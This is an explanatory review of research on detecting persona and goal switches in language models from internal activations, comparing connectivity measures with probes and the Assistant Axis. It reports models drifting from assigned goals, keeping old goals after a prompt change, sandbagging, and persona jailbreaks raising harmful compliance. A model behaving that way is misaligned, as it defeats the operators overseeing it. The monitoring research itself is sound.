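# Detecting mode switches inside language models from changes in internal connectivity

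## Long conversations, internal activity and the idea of watching connectivity

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its behaviour can change over a long conversation, or a long run as an agent that uses tools and edits files. A *mode* is a persona, goal, style or other pattern of behaviour that a model keeps up over a long stretch of text, and a *mode switch* is a change from one mode to another at an identifiable point. One way to look for mode switches while a model runs, adapted from brain imaging, is to measure how strongly the model's internal parts vary together and treat a change in that pattern as a sign that the mode has changed. Neuroscientists call the equivalent measurement in the brain dynamic functional connectivity, and they disagree about how much it reveals.

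Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, studied a real working session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. At twelve points they copied the conversation, asked the copy a question unrelated to the work, and then discarded the copy so that the questions could not affect the session. One question was "What's your favorite programming language and why?" For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The model disclaimed any preference after the filler, as coding assistants usually do, but in a copy taken late in the real session it named Python as its favorite.

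Ding and colleagues use "persona drift" only for a change in the observable manner of the answers, and they do not assume that some inner persona has changed. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed during a conversation. Two answers to the same question can therefore differ only because of the earlier text or because of chance, since models usually pick their words partly at random. The earlier text can affect the answer only through the model's internal activity, so there must be some internal difference for an observer with access to that activity to look for. It is much less clear which feature of the activity carries the change, and whether the observer could identify it in time to act.

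### The parts of a transformer

Models process text in *tokens*, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token of English at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. The *context* is all the text available to the model when it produces the next token: the user's messages, the output of tools, and what the model has already written. The stretches of context in the coding experiment were about 30,000 characters long, or roughly 7,500 tokens at four characters each.

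Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of *layers*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms of the *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each token has its own residual stream, which at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

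Some of what the layers add comes from *attention heads*. A head reads information from the residual streams of earlier tokens and writes it into the stream of the current one. The heads in a layer work in parallel, each adding its own contribution. The rest of the network, the MLP layers, processes each token separately. Attention is therefore the only internal path by which earlier text can affect how the current token is processed. Whatever in the coding session led to the answer about Python reached it through the heads, which makes them a natural place to look. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta with freely available weights, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all.

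An *activation* is a number that a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Anyone who runs the model themselves can record as many activations as they can store. Researchers often use these recordings to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To build a probe for persona, a researcher would collect activations from passages where the model keeps to its usual character and passages where it does not, then fit the probe's weights to best separate the two sets.

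### Activations as a time series

The model processes tokens in order, so each internal component produces a sequence of values, one per token. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, treat this sequence as a time series, with tokens as the time steps. They arrange one layer's activations in a table with a row for each "neuron" (their term for an entry of the layer's hidden-state vector) and a column for each token. Then they compute the correlation between every pair of rows.

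Their measure is the Pearson correlation. For two series *x* and *y* over *T* tokens, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t-\bar{x})^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For each token, the numerator multiplies one series' distance from its average by the other's. The product is positive when both series are above average or both are below, and negative when one is above and the other below. The denominator removes the effect of scale, so the result always lies between −1 and +1. A value of +1 means the two series rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 means one falls in proportion as the other rises, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

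An attention head outputs a vector for each token, which first has to be reduced to a single number. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector's length, which measures how much the head added to the residual stream at that token but ignores the direction. For Llama-3.1-8B this gives 1,024 series and 523,776 distinct pairs to correlate.

The choice of component can affect the connectivity a researcher measures. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the axes of the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would preserve the length of a head's output, but generally not the correlation between two single entries of the stream. Correlations between individual entries may therefore depend partly on the axes that training happened to produce.

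### How active a part is, and how two parts vary together

A probe and a correlation respond to different kinds of change. Suppose that a model has only two channels, A and B, and that an observer records both over eight tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Channel B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

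Each channel has the same average, 2.5, and the same spread over tokens 1 to 4 as over tokens 5 to 8. The average output of a simple weighted-sum probe is therefore identical in the two halves, whatever the weights. The correlation between the channels does change. In tokens 1 to 4, A and B tend to rise together, and the formula gives 3/5, or +0.6. In tokens 5 to 8, they tend to move in opposite directions, and the correlation is −0.6. Over all eight tokens it is exactly zero, so an observer who computed it once for the whole recording would conclude that the channels were unrelated.

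The level of activity is a *first-order* signal and the correlation is a *second-order* one. *Challenges in the measurement and interpretation of dynamic functional connectivity* (Laumann, Snyder and Gratton, 2024) explains these statistical terms by the power to which the measurements enter the calculation. A correlation is second-order because it multiplies pairs of measurements, whereas an average only adds them up. The variance of a correlation over time, which many studies of changing connectivity try to estimate, is a fourth-order statistic, and higher-order statistics need more data for the same precision.

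In the opposite case, the level changes but the connectivity does not. Suppose B keeps its first pattern throughout, and both channels rise by 10 from token 5 onwards. Any sensible first-order monitor would catch the jump at once. The correlation within each half stays at +0.6, because the channels still move together as before, but the correlation over all eight tokens is 0.98, because the shared jump dominates. An observer who computed the correlation over a window that straddled the jump would report a sharp rise in connectivity when only the level had changed. So a first-order change can trigger a second-order alarm, and a probe might have caught that change sooner and with less work.

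### Functional connectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have much more experience with such correlations. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygenation as a stand-in for nerve cell activity. The scanner typically takes an image every few seconds, which yields a time series for each point in the brain (*Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, 2009). *Functional connectivity* is the statistical dependence between two such series, and researchers usually estimate it as a correlation.

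Functional connectivity does not require a physical link, despite its name. *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* (2013) contrasts functional connectivity, which is a dependence between regions whatever its cause, with *effective* connectivity, which is the influence one neural system exerts over another. Two regions may correlate because one drives the other, because a third drives both, or because the person in the scanner moved.

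*Questions and controversies in the study of time-varying functional connectivity* (Lurie, Kessler and colleagues, 2020) traces how the field came to study connectivity at rest and then over time. In 1995 Bharat Biswal and colleagues measured correlations between the motor cortex and other areas in people who were not performing a task. The pattern resembled the one that appears when people move. Correlations at rest were evidently related to how the brain is organised, and hundreds of studies went on to map them. Most of these studies computed a single correlation for each pair of regions over an entire scan, an approach known as *static* functional connectivity.

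But people who lie in a scanner with nothing to do don't stay in one state. Their attention wanders, and some of them get drowsy. A single number for the whole scan averages over these changes, just as the two-channel example averaged +0.6 and −0.6 to zero. Researchers therefore began to estimate connectivity over shorter stretches and follow how it varied, hoping to track thought that no experimenter had prompted. *Tools of the trade* (Iraji, Faghiri and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an imaginary brain that has only two sources of activity. This brain counts as temporally dynamic if the coupling between the two sources changes over time. When a task prompts a change, the researcher knows when to look. Lurie and colleagues consider spontaneous changes substantially harder to detect, because they arise from unknown causes and at seemingly random times. Anyone who monitors a language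 model faces the same difficulty, because the transcript may not show when the mode changes.

Measured connectivity also fluctuates when nothing of interest has happened. A process is *stationary* if its statistical properties stay constant over time, even though the measured values vary. Laumann and colleagues give the example of a frictionless pendulum, whose position keeps changing but whose swings always take the same time unless something outside pushes it. Likewise, a measured correlation may vary from one stretch to the next even though the underlying correlation is constant.

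Li and colleagues map brain-imaging terms onto transformers. Attention heads stand in for brain regions, the residual stream for the nerve fibres that connect them, and running the model over a large and varied body of text for the resting scan. They describe the analogy as purely methodological and do not claim that transformers work as brains do. This seems right, since the statistics apply to any set of time series. A language model is in some ways easier to study than a brain, because an observer can record its activations directly, without a proxy such as blood oxygenation. A detector would be at a disadvantage, however, because it would have only the latest stretch of a single conversation, whereas Li and colleagues compute each correlation over tens of thousands of tokens from many texts.

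An alarm can work without a causal explanation. Lurie and colleagues warn against confusing a correlation with the interaction that researchers hope to infer from it, but add that connectivity estimates can be useful clinical markers regardless of what they reveal about mechanism. Similarly, a correlation between two attention heads could serve as a warning sign even if nobody knew why they were correlated, as long as the correlation changed when the mode changed and rarely at other times.

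### The case for a connectivity detector

The argument for building such a detector has four steps, all of which must hold. The following sections test each step against the evidence.

1. **Modes exist and change at identifiable points.** The answer about Python shows that a real session and a filler text lead to different answers. It does not show that there was a moment in the session when one manner gave way to the other. If the change is *drift*, a gradual shift with no single point at which it happens, then there is no correct moment for an alarm.

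2. **A change of mode alters how components vary together.** A new persona could raise or lower the activity of certain components and leave their correlations as they were, like the two channels that both jumped by 10. Internal activity has to differ somehow between two modes, but nothing guarantees that the difference lies in connectivity.

3. **An observer can estimate the alteration from a stretch of text short enough to be useful.** A correlation takes many tokens to estimate, and the model carries on working in the meantime. A command that deletes a directory may be only a dozen tokens long.

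4. **The estimate adds something to simpler signals, with tolerably few false alarms.** A linear probe costs one weighted sum per token, so a detector that has to track half a million correlations needs to catch switches that the probe misses, or catch them sooner. Long runs also make small error rates expensive. At one check per agent step, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 96 false alarms over the 9,643 steps of the coding session.

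## What counts as a mode switch

The claim that modes exist and change at identifiable points is about behaviour, so the evidence for it must be behavioural too. Researchers have also measured persona drift in activations, but using activations to label switches would make any test of an activation-based detector circular.

### Personas, goals and behavioural regimes

A *persona* is the character a model answers as: the identity it claims, the preferences it expresses and the manner it maintains. An observer can recognise a change of persona by asking the same questions at different times. Ding and colleagues ask 25 questions, from "Who are you?" to "Are we friends?", and use another language model as a judge to score each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, told models to play fictional characters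 such as HAL 9000. Their judge rated every reply on a five-point scale for how well it fit the character's background, for its style, and for whether it avoided slips such as mentioning being a language model.

A *goal* is the outcome that a model's actions serve. It is easiest to recognise when two goals require incompatible actions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. They sorted the stocks into two groups, one for each goal, so every purchase counted towards one or the other. They judged a model's goal by its purchases rather than by its own account, which may be unreliable, although the two agreed well in their experiments.

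A *behavioural regime* is a stable set of habits that a conversation settles into regardless of topic, such as constant flattery or repeated comments on the conversation itself. Observers identify it by how often such traits appear over many turns. The definition follows Ko and Geiping's *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), which takes the word "attractor" from dynamical systems, where it means a state that a system tends towards from many starting points.

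One kind of mode can change without the others. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, may change its goal but keep exactly the same manner. Even within a persona, some parts change more than others. In six models that Ding and colleagues tested in full, a real coding session changed answers to plain identity questions by only 0.09 points on average, but changed answers about the model's relationship with the user by 0.63. The models' manner had shifted, but they still gave their usual answer to "Who are you?", so a monitor that checked only that answer would have missed most of the change.

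### Drift, new topics and requests

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) formally defines the step at which an agent begins to drift. The definition uses the set of all action sequences that would carry out the task faithfully. Drift begins at step *d* if the agent's actions match one of these sequences at every step before *d*, and if from *d* onwards no faithful sequence fits any more. The second condition covers the rest of the run, so an observer can only check it afterwards. The definition also allows an agent to return to the task for a while and leave it again, for example because a step towards an attacker's aim is also a legitimate step.

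A mode switch is a transition between two periods of steady but different behaviour, and it is short compared with either period. In gradual drift, the behaviour keeps changing. Both have a first wrong step, so finding one is not enough to identify a switch.

A detector can wrongly flag a change of topic as a mode switch. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted contradictions, abrupt changes of topic and irrelevant remarks into conversations at known turns. A detector that used only token statistics caught all nine insertions in every condition. But a user who moves from a tax return to holiday plans has not changed the model's persona or goal, so each topic change would have been a false alarm if the detector had been looking for mode switches. A fair test therefore needs conversations in which the topic changes while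 the mode stays the same.

Role-play on request is harder to classify. If a user asks the model to play a pirate, the persona changes at a known point and the new one may last for many turns, so the change meets the definition of a mode switch. An operator has no reason to want an alarm, however, because the model did what the user asked. The transcript shows whether the user requested the change, but internal activity may not. Requested role-play is useful for testing whether a detector responds to persona changes at all, but it should be counted separately from unrequested changes.

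### How personas change

The clearest documented case of an abrupt persona change is in Fraile Navarro's *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026). In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, answered an ordinary greeting by referring to Paul as somebody else and denying that it could reach its user on Discord. This came just after a series of automated "heartbeat" checks, and Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetition had gradually weakened the persona.

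Experiments ruled that out. When the software sent Paul's description with every turn, as part of the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation), none of 46 trials failed, including one that replayed the original incident word for word. The cause was a software fault. The program sent the description when a session started but omitted it when the session resumed, although the conversation history stayed intact. When Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed. After a single heartbeat, ten out of ten sessions failed, and increasing the number of heartbeats to fifteen made failure no more likely. Restoring the description brought Paul back in all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro tried it.

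This switch had an identifiable cause, but a transcript would not reliably have shown when it happened. When the greeting left out the name Paul, none of ten agents behaved oddly, yet all ten identified themselves as Claude when asked directly. The switch also did not always happen as soon as the description was lost. After a conversation with a person that often referred to the persona, none of 20 agents treated Paul as a third party, even though the description was already gone. Because the fault was in the text sent to the model, a log of the system prompts would have revealed it without access to activations.

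Most other persona studies describe slower change. In an early study, *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), pairs of chatbots with different instructions talked to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both long superseded, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. Luz de Araujo and colleagues later tested seven models in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost their assigned character and came to resemble the same model with no character, especially when the user was asking for practical help. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a similar return to each model's default style over 100 turns, with sarcastic personas becoming less hostile and cold ones becoming warmer.

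Smooth curves like these can hide abrupt switches because they are averages. Suppose that in each of 100 conversations a model stays perfectly in character until some random round and then drops the character at once. The average score would decline steadily even though each switch was abrupt. The curves that Luz de Araujo and colleagues plot combine several characters and models, so ruling out abrupt changes at scattered times would require curves of single conversations.

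Ding and colleagues plot each session separately. In the first of their study's two parts, they compared the long coding session with filler text on 23 models from ten organisations, at up to 12 positions. On five questions about coding, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 positions, the change ranged from a drop of 0.83 points to a rise of 0.15. Claude had written the transcript, so this part shows how other models respond to a conversation they didn't write, and they may drift differently in their own.

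The second part followed one model, Claude Sonnet 5, through 57 sessions. The average gap was small, about 0.17 points. It was already present a tenth of the way into the sessions and then shrank slightly. The method detected no trend or sudden jump in any single session. The researchers also examined *compaction*, when the coding tool compresses the earlier conversation to save space, because a persona could plausibly reset at that point. Over 169 compactions, the gap changed by 0.03 points on average, within the 0.08-point margin they had set in advance as too small to matter.

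To see when the gap first appears, they sampled the first 1,500 agent steps of the original session more densely, with 25 answers per position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already showed a gap of 0.68 at step 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gap rose from almost zero at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. This rise is the closest thing to a switch in the data, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap at step 25 runs from 0.20 to 1.12. Claude Opus 4.1 never showed a clear gap.

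There are two reasons to doubt that the change at step 25 is an event in the session. First, shuffled pieces of real sessions and text from unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the session itself did, so the model may be responding to the kind of text in its context. Second, when the shift is present from the first step, the session has no earlier stretch in the old mode. A detector that compares the latest tokens with earlier ones in the same session would miss even a large shift, so it would need a reference from other conversations.

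### How goals change

Arike and colleagues score a change of goal against a baseline run in which nothing pushes the agent off course. If φ is the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that fit its assigned goal, the score is

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

An agent that invests 80 percent of its budget correctly in the baseline and 60 percent under pressure has a drift score of 0.2. The pressure came from news articles and emails, such as one from a pension fund begging for better returns. When the prompt simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt greatly reduced the drift.

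In a second set-up, the agents had to pursue a temporary goal, such as profit, until they met a target, and then return to their main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but after long temporary phases it sometimes failed to sell all of the old ones. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that agents were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. When they replaced those actions with random characters, agents became more likely to produce nonsense as the number of replaced actions grew.

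In this set-up, the agent fails by not switching when it should, so a detector that relies on changes would miss the failed runs.

The score also hides abrupt changes because it is cumulative. If an agent invests perfectly for 15 steps and then puts everything into the wrong stocks, with the same budget at each step and a perfect baseline, its score is 0 at step 15, 0.25 at step 20 and 0.5 at step 30. The score rises gradually, as it would under drift, even though the agent switched in a single step. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulation but replaces the cumulative score with one based on what the agent holds at each step, which can jump or recover at once.

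They found that models from 2025 resisted the pressure much better. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o mini showed little or no drift. Several lost this resistance when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. As in the coding sessions, the models that continued to drift inherited the new mode from the transcript and were in it from their first step.

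Another of their experiments is close to the kind needed to test a detector. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. Models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

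Here the exact step of the switch is known, and the model's behaviour is steady before and after it. But the researchers requested the change by altering the text, and new text changes activations whether or not the goal changes too. The runs in which a model ignored the new prompt can serve as a control, because they contain the same edit without the change of goal. A detector that fires equally often whether the model obeys or ignores the prompt is responding to the edit. The best comparison would use runs from a single model that sometimes obeys and sometimes doesn't.

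### How conversations settle into a regime

Ko and Geiping had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against either a copy of themselves or a different model. They turned each reply into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the average embedding for the topic. The result should reflect how the models talk more than the topic itself, so this is one practical way to handle topic changes.

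When copies of one model debated each other, the conversations started in a region common to all the models, then moved over the turns towards a region specific to that model. The models also separated this way when the debaters had no assigned side, and repeated runs ended in similar places. The regimes differed in recognisable ways, such as how much the models commented on the conversation itself. A judge model scored this from 0 to 1, giving 0.33 to Claude Haiku and 0.12 to Qwen 3.5. When different models were paired, GPT-4.1 nano moved on average two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end region, and Claude Haiku about a quarter.

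The numerical evidence that these regions are separate is weaker than it looks. For each model *A*, Ko and Geiping divide the mean squared distance between its end points and those of the nearest other model *B* by the spread of *A*'s own end points. They take a result above 1 as a sign of separation. But the mean squared distance between two sets of points is the sum of both spreads and the squared distance between their centres:

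$$S(A) = \frac{W_A + W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A} = 1 + \frac{W_B + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W_A}$$

Here *W* is the spread of a set and *μ* is its centre. The score cannot be below 1, and two sets with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight published scores are below 2. The repeated runs are better evidence than these scores that the regimes exist.

They still don't show when a conversation enters one. The paths separate gradually, and most of the analysis concerns the final turn. Ko and Geiping also describe a well-known case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, in which more than 90 percent of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. These phases could be separated by switches, but they could equally be named parts of one gradual change.

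### Three cases that strain the definition

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and sometimes they appear to change strategy partway through, with phrases such as "Wait, let's re-evaluate." *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million such texts from fairly small models being trained on mathematics, crosswords and sliding-block puzzles, and found a change of strategy in about 6.3 percent. Models were usually less accurate when they changed strategy. On mathematics, the smallest model was right 14 percent of the time when it changed strategy and 33 percent when it didn't.

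Such a change of strategy is better treated as a change of method than as a mode switch, because the model is still working on the same problem in the same character, and the new strategy need not outlast the answer. It therefore belongs among the events that should not set off an alarm. The change is sudden and has a rough location in the text, which would be useful in a model case of a mode switch, but even the location is uncertain. The procedure counted a change only if the text contained a cue such as "wait", so it missed changes without a cue, and some of the cues it accepted may have been mere hesitation.

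A model that returns to its default after a long role-play has also switched modes. In the dialogues of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, models playing a character were at first more willing to answer harmful requests. As the character faded, they refused more often, until they behaved much like the model with no character. This change was arguably for the better, and a monitor that measured only distance from the default assistant would have registered the loss of the assigned persona as an improvement. Labelers therefore have to record which mode was in force beforehand and mark departures from that mode, whether or not the change was welcome.

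An agent that seems to drift from ambiguous instructions may not have switched modes. Menon and colleagues noticed that some agents expressed agreement with their assigned goal but still received a positive drift score. The prompt told them to use their full budget but did not make clear whether this included stocks they already held. GPT-5-mini, which had struggled before, followed the goal consistently when given an explicit prompt, so its earlier score may have reflected a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. In principle, the formal definition of drift allows for this, because a vague task has more faithful action sequences and drift begins only when the agent's actions fit none of them. In practice, someone has to write down the reasonable readings of the task before looking at the run.

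### Labels for testing a detector

The most exact way to get a switch time is to create the switch. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes pairs of agent runs that are byte-for-byte identical up to step *d* − 1. At step *d*, one run receives a directive to deviate, for example by taking on a role it has no authority for. The directive adds text that the other run lacks, so a detector may be reacting to the wording rather than the switch. The protocol also places the onset at the first step that breaks the rules and generally ignores preparation, so a detector that fired while the agent was preparing would score lower.

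For changes that occur without a directive, researchers depend on questions and judges. Several studies report how well judges agree, usually as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases in which two raters agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

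| Study | Question for the judge | Raters compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraile Navarro | Does the agent treat its persona as someone else? | Model and human | 0.80 |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | Does the working contain a change of strategy? | Model and human majority | 0.79 |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | How good is the answer, and how well does it fit the character? | Model and one human | 0.65 |
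| Ding and colleagues | How assistant-like is the answer, from 0 to 3? | Two models | 0.42 |

Judges do well at deciding whether something happened and less well at rating how much. The lowest figure is partly due to the scale, since the two models' scores were within one point of each other in 94 percent of cases. But a one-point difference matters when the effect is small. Over the 57 coding sessions, five judges from different model families disagreed even on the direction of the average change, with estimates ranging from −0.12 to +0.17. Judges can also disagree when there are too few answers. With five answers per condition, one judge found strong drift in Claude Haiku 4.5 and another found a slight change in the opposite direction, but with 125 per condition, both found a gap of more than 0.8.

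Raters sometimes disagree because their categories don't fit the answers. Fraile Navarro's original scheme had no clear category for an answer such as "Paul Opus 4.5 under the hood", which names both the persona and the model. After the coders disagreed, Fraile Navarro devised a second scheme based on which of the two was speaking as "I". *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) allowed for ambiguous cases from the start. It used three model judges to assess the first drifting action in each of 600 agent runs. Two matching votes decided the result, and a three-way split counted as ambiguous.

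All four kappas measure agreement on whether or how far behaviour changed. Detection delay, the number of tokens between a switch and the alarm, depends on agreement about *when* it changed. Twelve positions in a session of 9,643 steps are about 800 steps apart on average, which is far too widely spaced to measure a delay in tokens. The copying method of Ding and colleagues could locate the change more precisely. A researcher could question a copy from the midpoint between two positions, decide which half contains the change, and repeat. Ten rounds would narrow 800 steps to one. Each round would need enough answers to overcome the noise, and the method would work only if behaviour changed once between the two positions and stayed changed.

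When a model drifts gradually, no amount of questioning will find the right moment to label as a switch. A researcher can choose a threshold and call the crossing a switch, but the label then depends on the threshold. If a persona score falls evenly from 5 to 3 over 100 rounds, it crosses 4.5 at round 25 and 4 at round 50. Lowering the threshold by half a point, which is less than judges often disagree by, moves the switch by 25 rounds. A good detector of abrupt change could therefore score badly against such labels.

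It is unclear whether a well-timed alarm helps against gradual drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns in which models played a student with ADHD, while four judges rated the behaviour every four turns. In some conversations a drop in the ratings triggered a reminder of the persona, and in others the reminder came at fixed times. They found no evidence that the triggered reminders worked better. Reminders with fixed wording slowed the drift by 22 to 38 percent, while instructions written to correct the particular lapse slowed it by 87 percent, though this last condition was exploratory. For slow changes, a monitor that measures how far behaviour has moved from a reference, and in what respect, may be more useful than one that detects when a change happens.

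## The simpler alternative: reading activity along one direction

A monitor can use a single number per token to measure how far a model has moved from a reference. It needs a *direction* in the residual stream, a list of weights that points from one kind of behaviour towards another. The number is the *projection*, the weighted sum of the activations, as in a linear probe, and it grows as the activations move towards the second behaviour. This first-order signal takes very little extra computation because the model already computes the activations.

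Researchers usually find a direction by subtracting one set of activations from another. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how Chen and colleagues did this in 2025. They prompted models to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to suppress it, and called the difference between the two sets of activations a *persona vector*. They could monitor the trait by projecting activations onto the vector, or strengthen it by adding the vector to the activations, which is called *steering*. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) objects that ordinary users of proprietary models cannot do this because they have no access to the activations. The same objection applies to methods based on connectivity.

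*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors from early in a model's first stage of training still steered the finished model. The evidence on whether a direction keeps its meaning over a long conversation is less reassuring.

### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates a model's default assistant from the other characters it can play. They used the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

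They began with a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. The questions were meant to bring out differences of character. One, for example, asked how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model then sorted the answers into full, partial and no role-play, and the researchers dropped any role with fewer than ten usable answers. For each remaining role, they averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens of the answers. This gave one vector per role, or two if the model had played it both fully and partially.

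They also recorded the default assistant's answers to the same questions, with no system prompt or with a neutral one. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average of the *R* fully played roles:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bar{h}_r$$

A second method, *principal component analysis*, gave a similar direction. Its first component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Lu and colleagues applied the method to the role vectors alone, without marking any of them as assistant-like. In all three models, the first component ran from fantastical or bohemian characters to roles such as reviewer, analyst and consultant, and the default assistant lay close to the second end. The cosine similarity between this component and the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer, where 1 means identical directions and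 0 means directions at right angles. The axis is therefore not just a product of the subtraction. Lu and colleagues still recommend the subtraction for other models, because the first component might represent something else in those models.

To follow a conversation, they project the model's activations on the axis and average over the *n<sub>k</sub>* tokens of its *k*-th reply:

$$p_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \langle h_i, v\rangle$$

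The average smooths out fluctuations from token to token, but it can't be completed until the reply ends. A monitor that had to act sooner would need to average over fewer tokens.

The monitor should also read only the model's own tokens. In a small experiment with Qwen 3 32B, *Where is the Mind?* used a conversation that gradually leads the model to describe itself as conscious. Holding the model near the assistant end of the axis while it wrote its replies changed the readings on those replies, but hardly affected the readings on the user's messages. On the user's messages, the axis apparently reflects something about the user, so a monitor that averaged over the whole transcript would mix that with the readings on the model's replies.

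### Which conversations move the reading

Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four domains. The three models they tested all stayed in the assistant's range during coding and writing help, drifting only slightly. All three moved much further towards the other end of the direction in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. These results held whichever of three models played the user. The coding result may not extend to long agent runs, since Ding and colleagues found behavioural drift in sessions of thousands of steps.

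Lu and colleagues plot some single conversations as well as averages over many. In one, the projection and Qwen's behaviour changed together. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. The projection was low from the start, fell further when the user asked about the character's background, and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations. Once the projection had returned to the assistant's range, Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, after consistently complying with earlier ones.

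Much of the reading can be predicted without access to activations. Lu and colleagues used embeddings of user messages to predict the projection of the next reply. The embeddings explained 53 to 77 percent of the variance in the projection, but only 10 percent of the variance in its change from the previous reply. If consecutive messages were unrelated, the second figure should be about half the first. It is probably much lower because messages within a conversation resemble each other, so most of the predictable variation is between conversations, for example between one about grief and one about code. A switch detector depends on variation within a conversation, and it also has to outperform a simple classifier that uses only the user's messages.

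The projection is moderately correlated with harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening turns, then followed each with 440 harmful requests, one at a time. The projection in the opening turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, explaining 15 to 27 percent of the variance. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while replies far from it sometimes did, depending on the character. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

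One number cannot separate such characters. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, to account for 70 percent of the variation among roles. The axis could also miss a change of goal that doesn't affect the assistant's manner, as in sandbagging.

*Activation capping* uses the axis to control the model. Whenever the projection falls below a set minimum, the software adds just enough of the axis to bring it back up, at several layers at once. This cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards by assigning it a character) by nearly 60 percent without impairing performance on four capability tests. Anthropic's summary of the work gives a reduction of roughly 50 percent instead.

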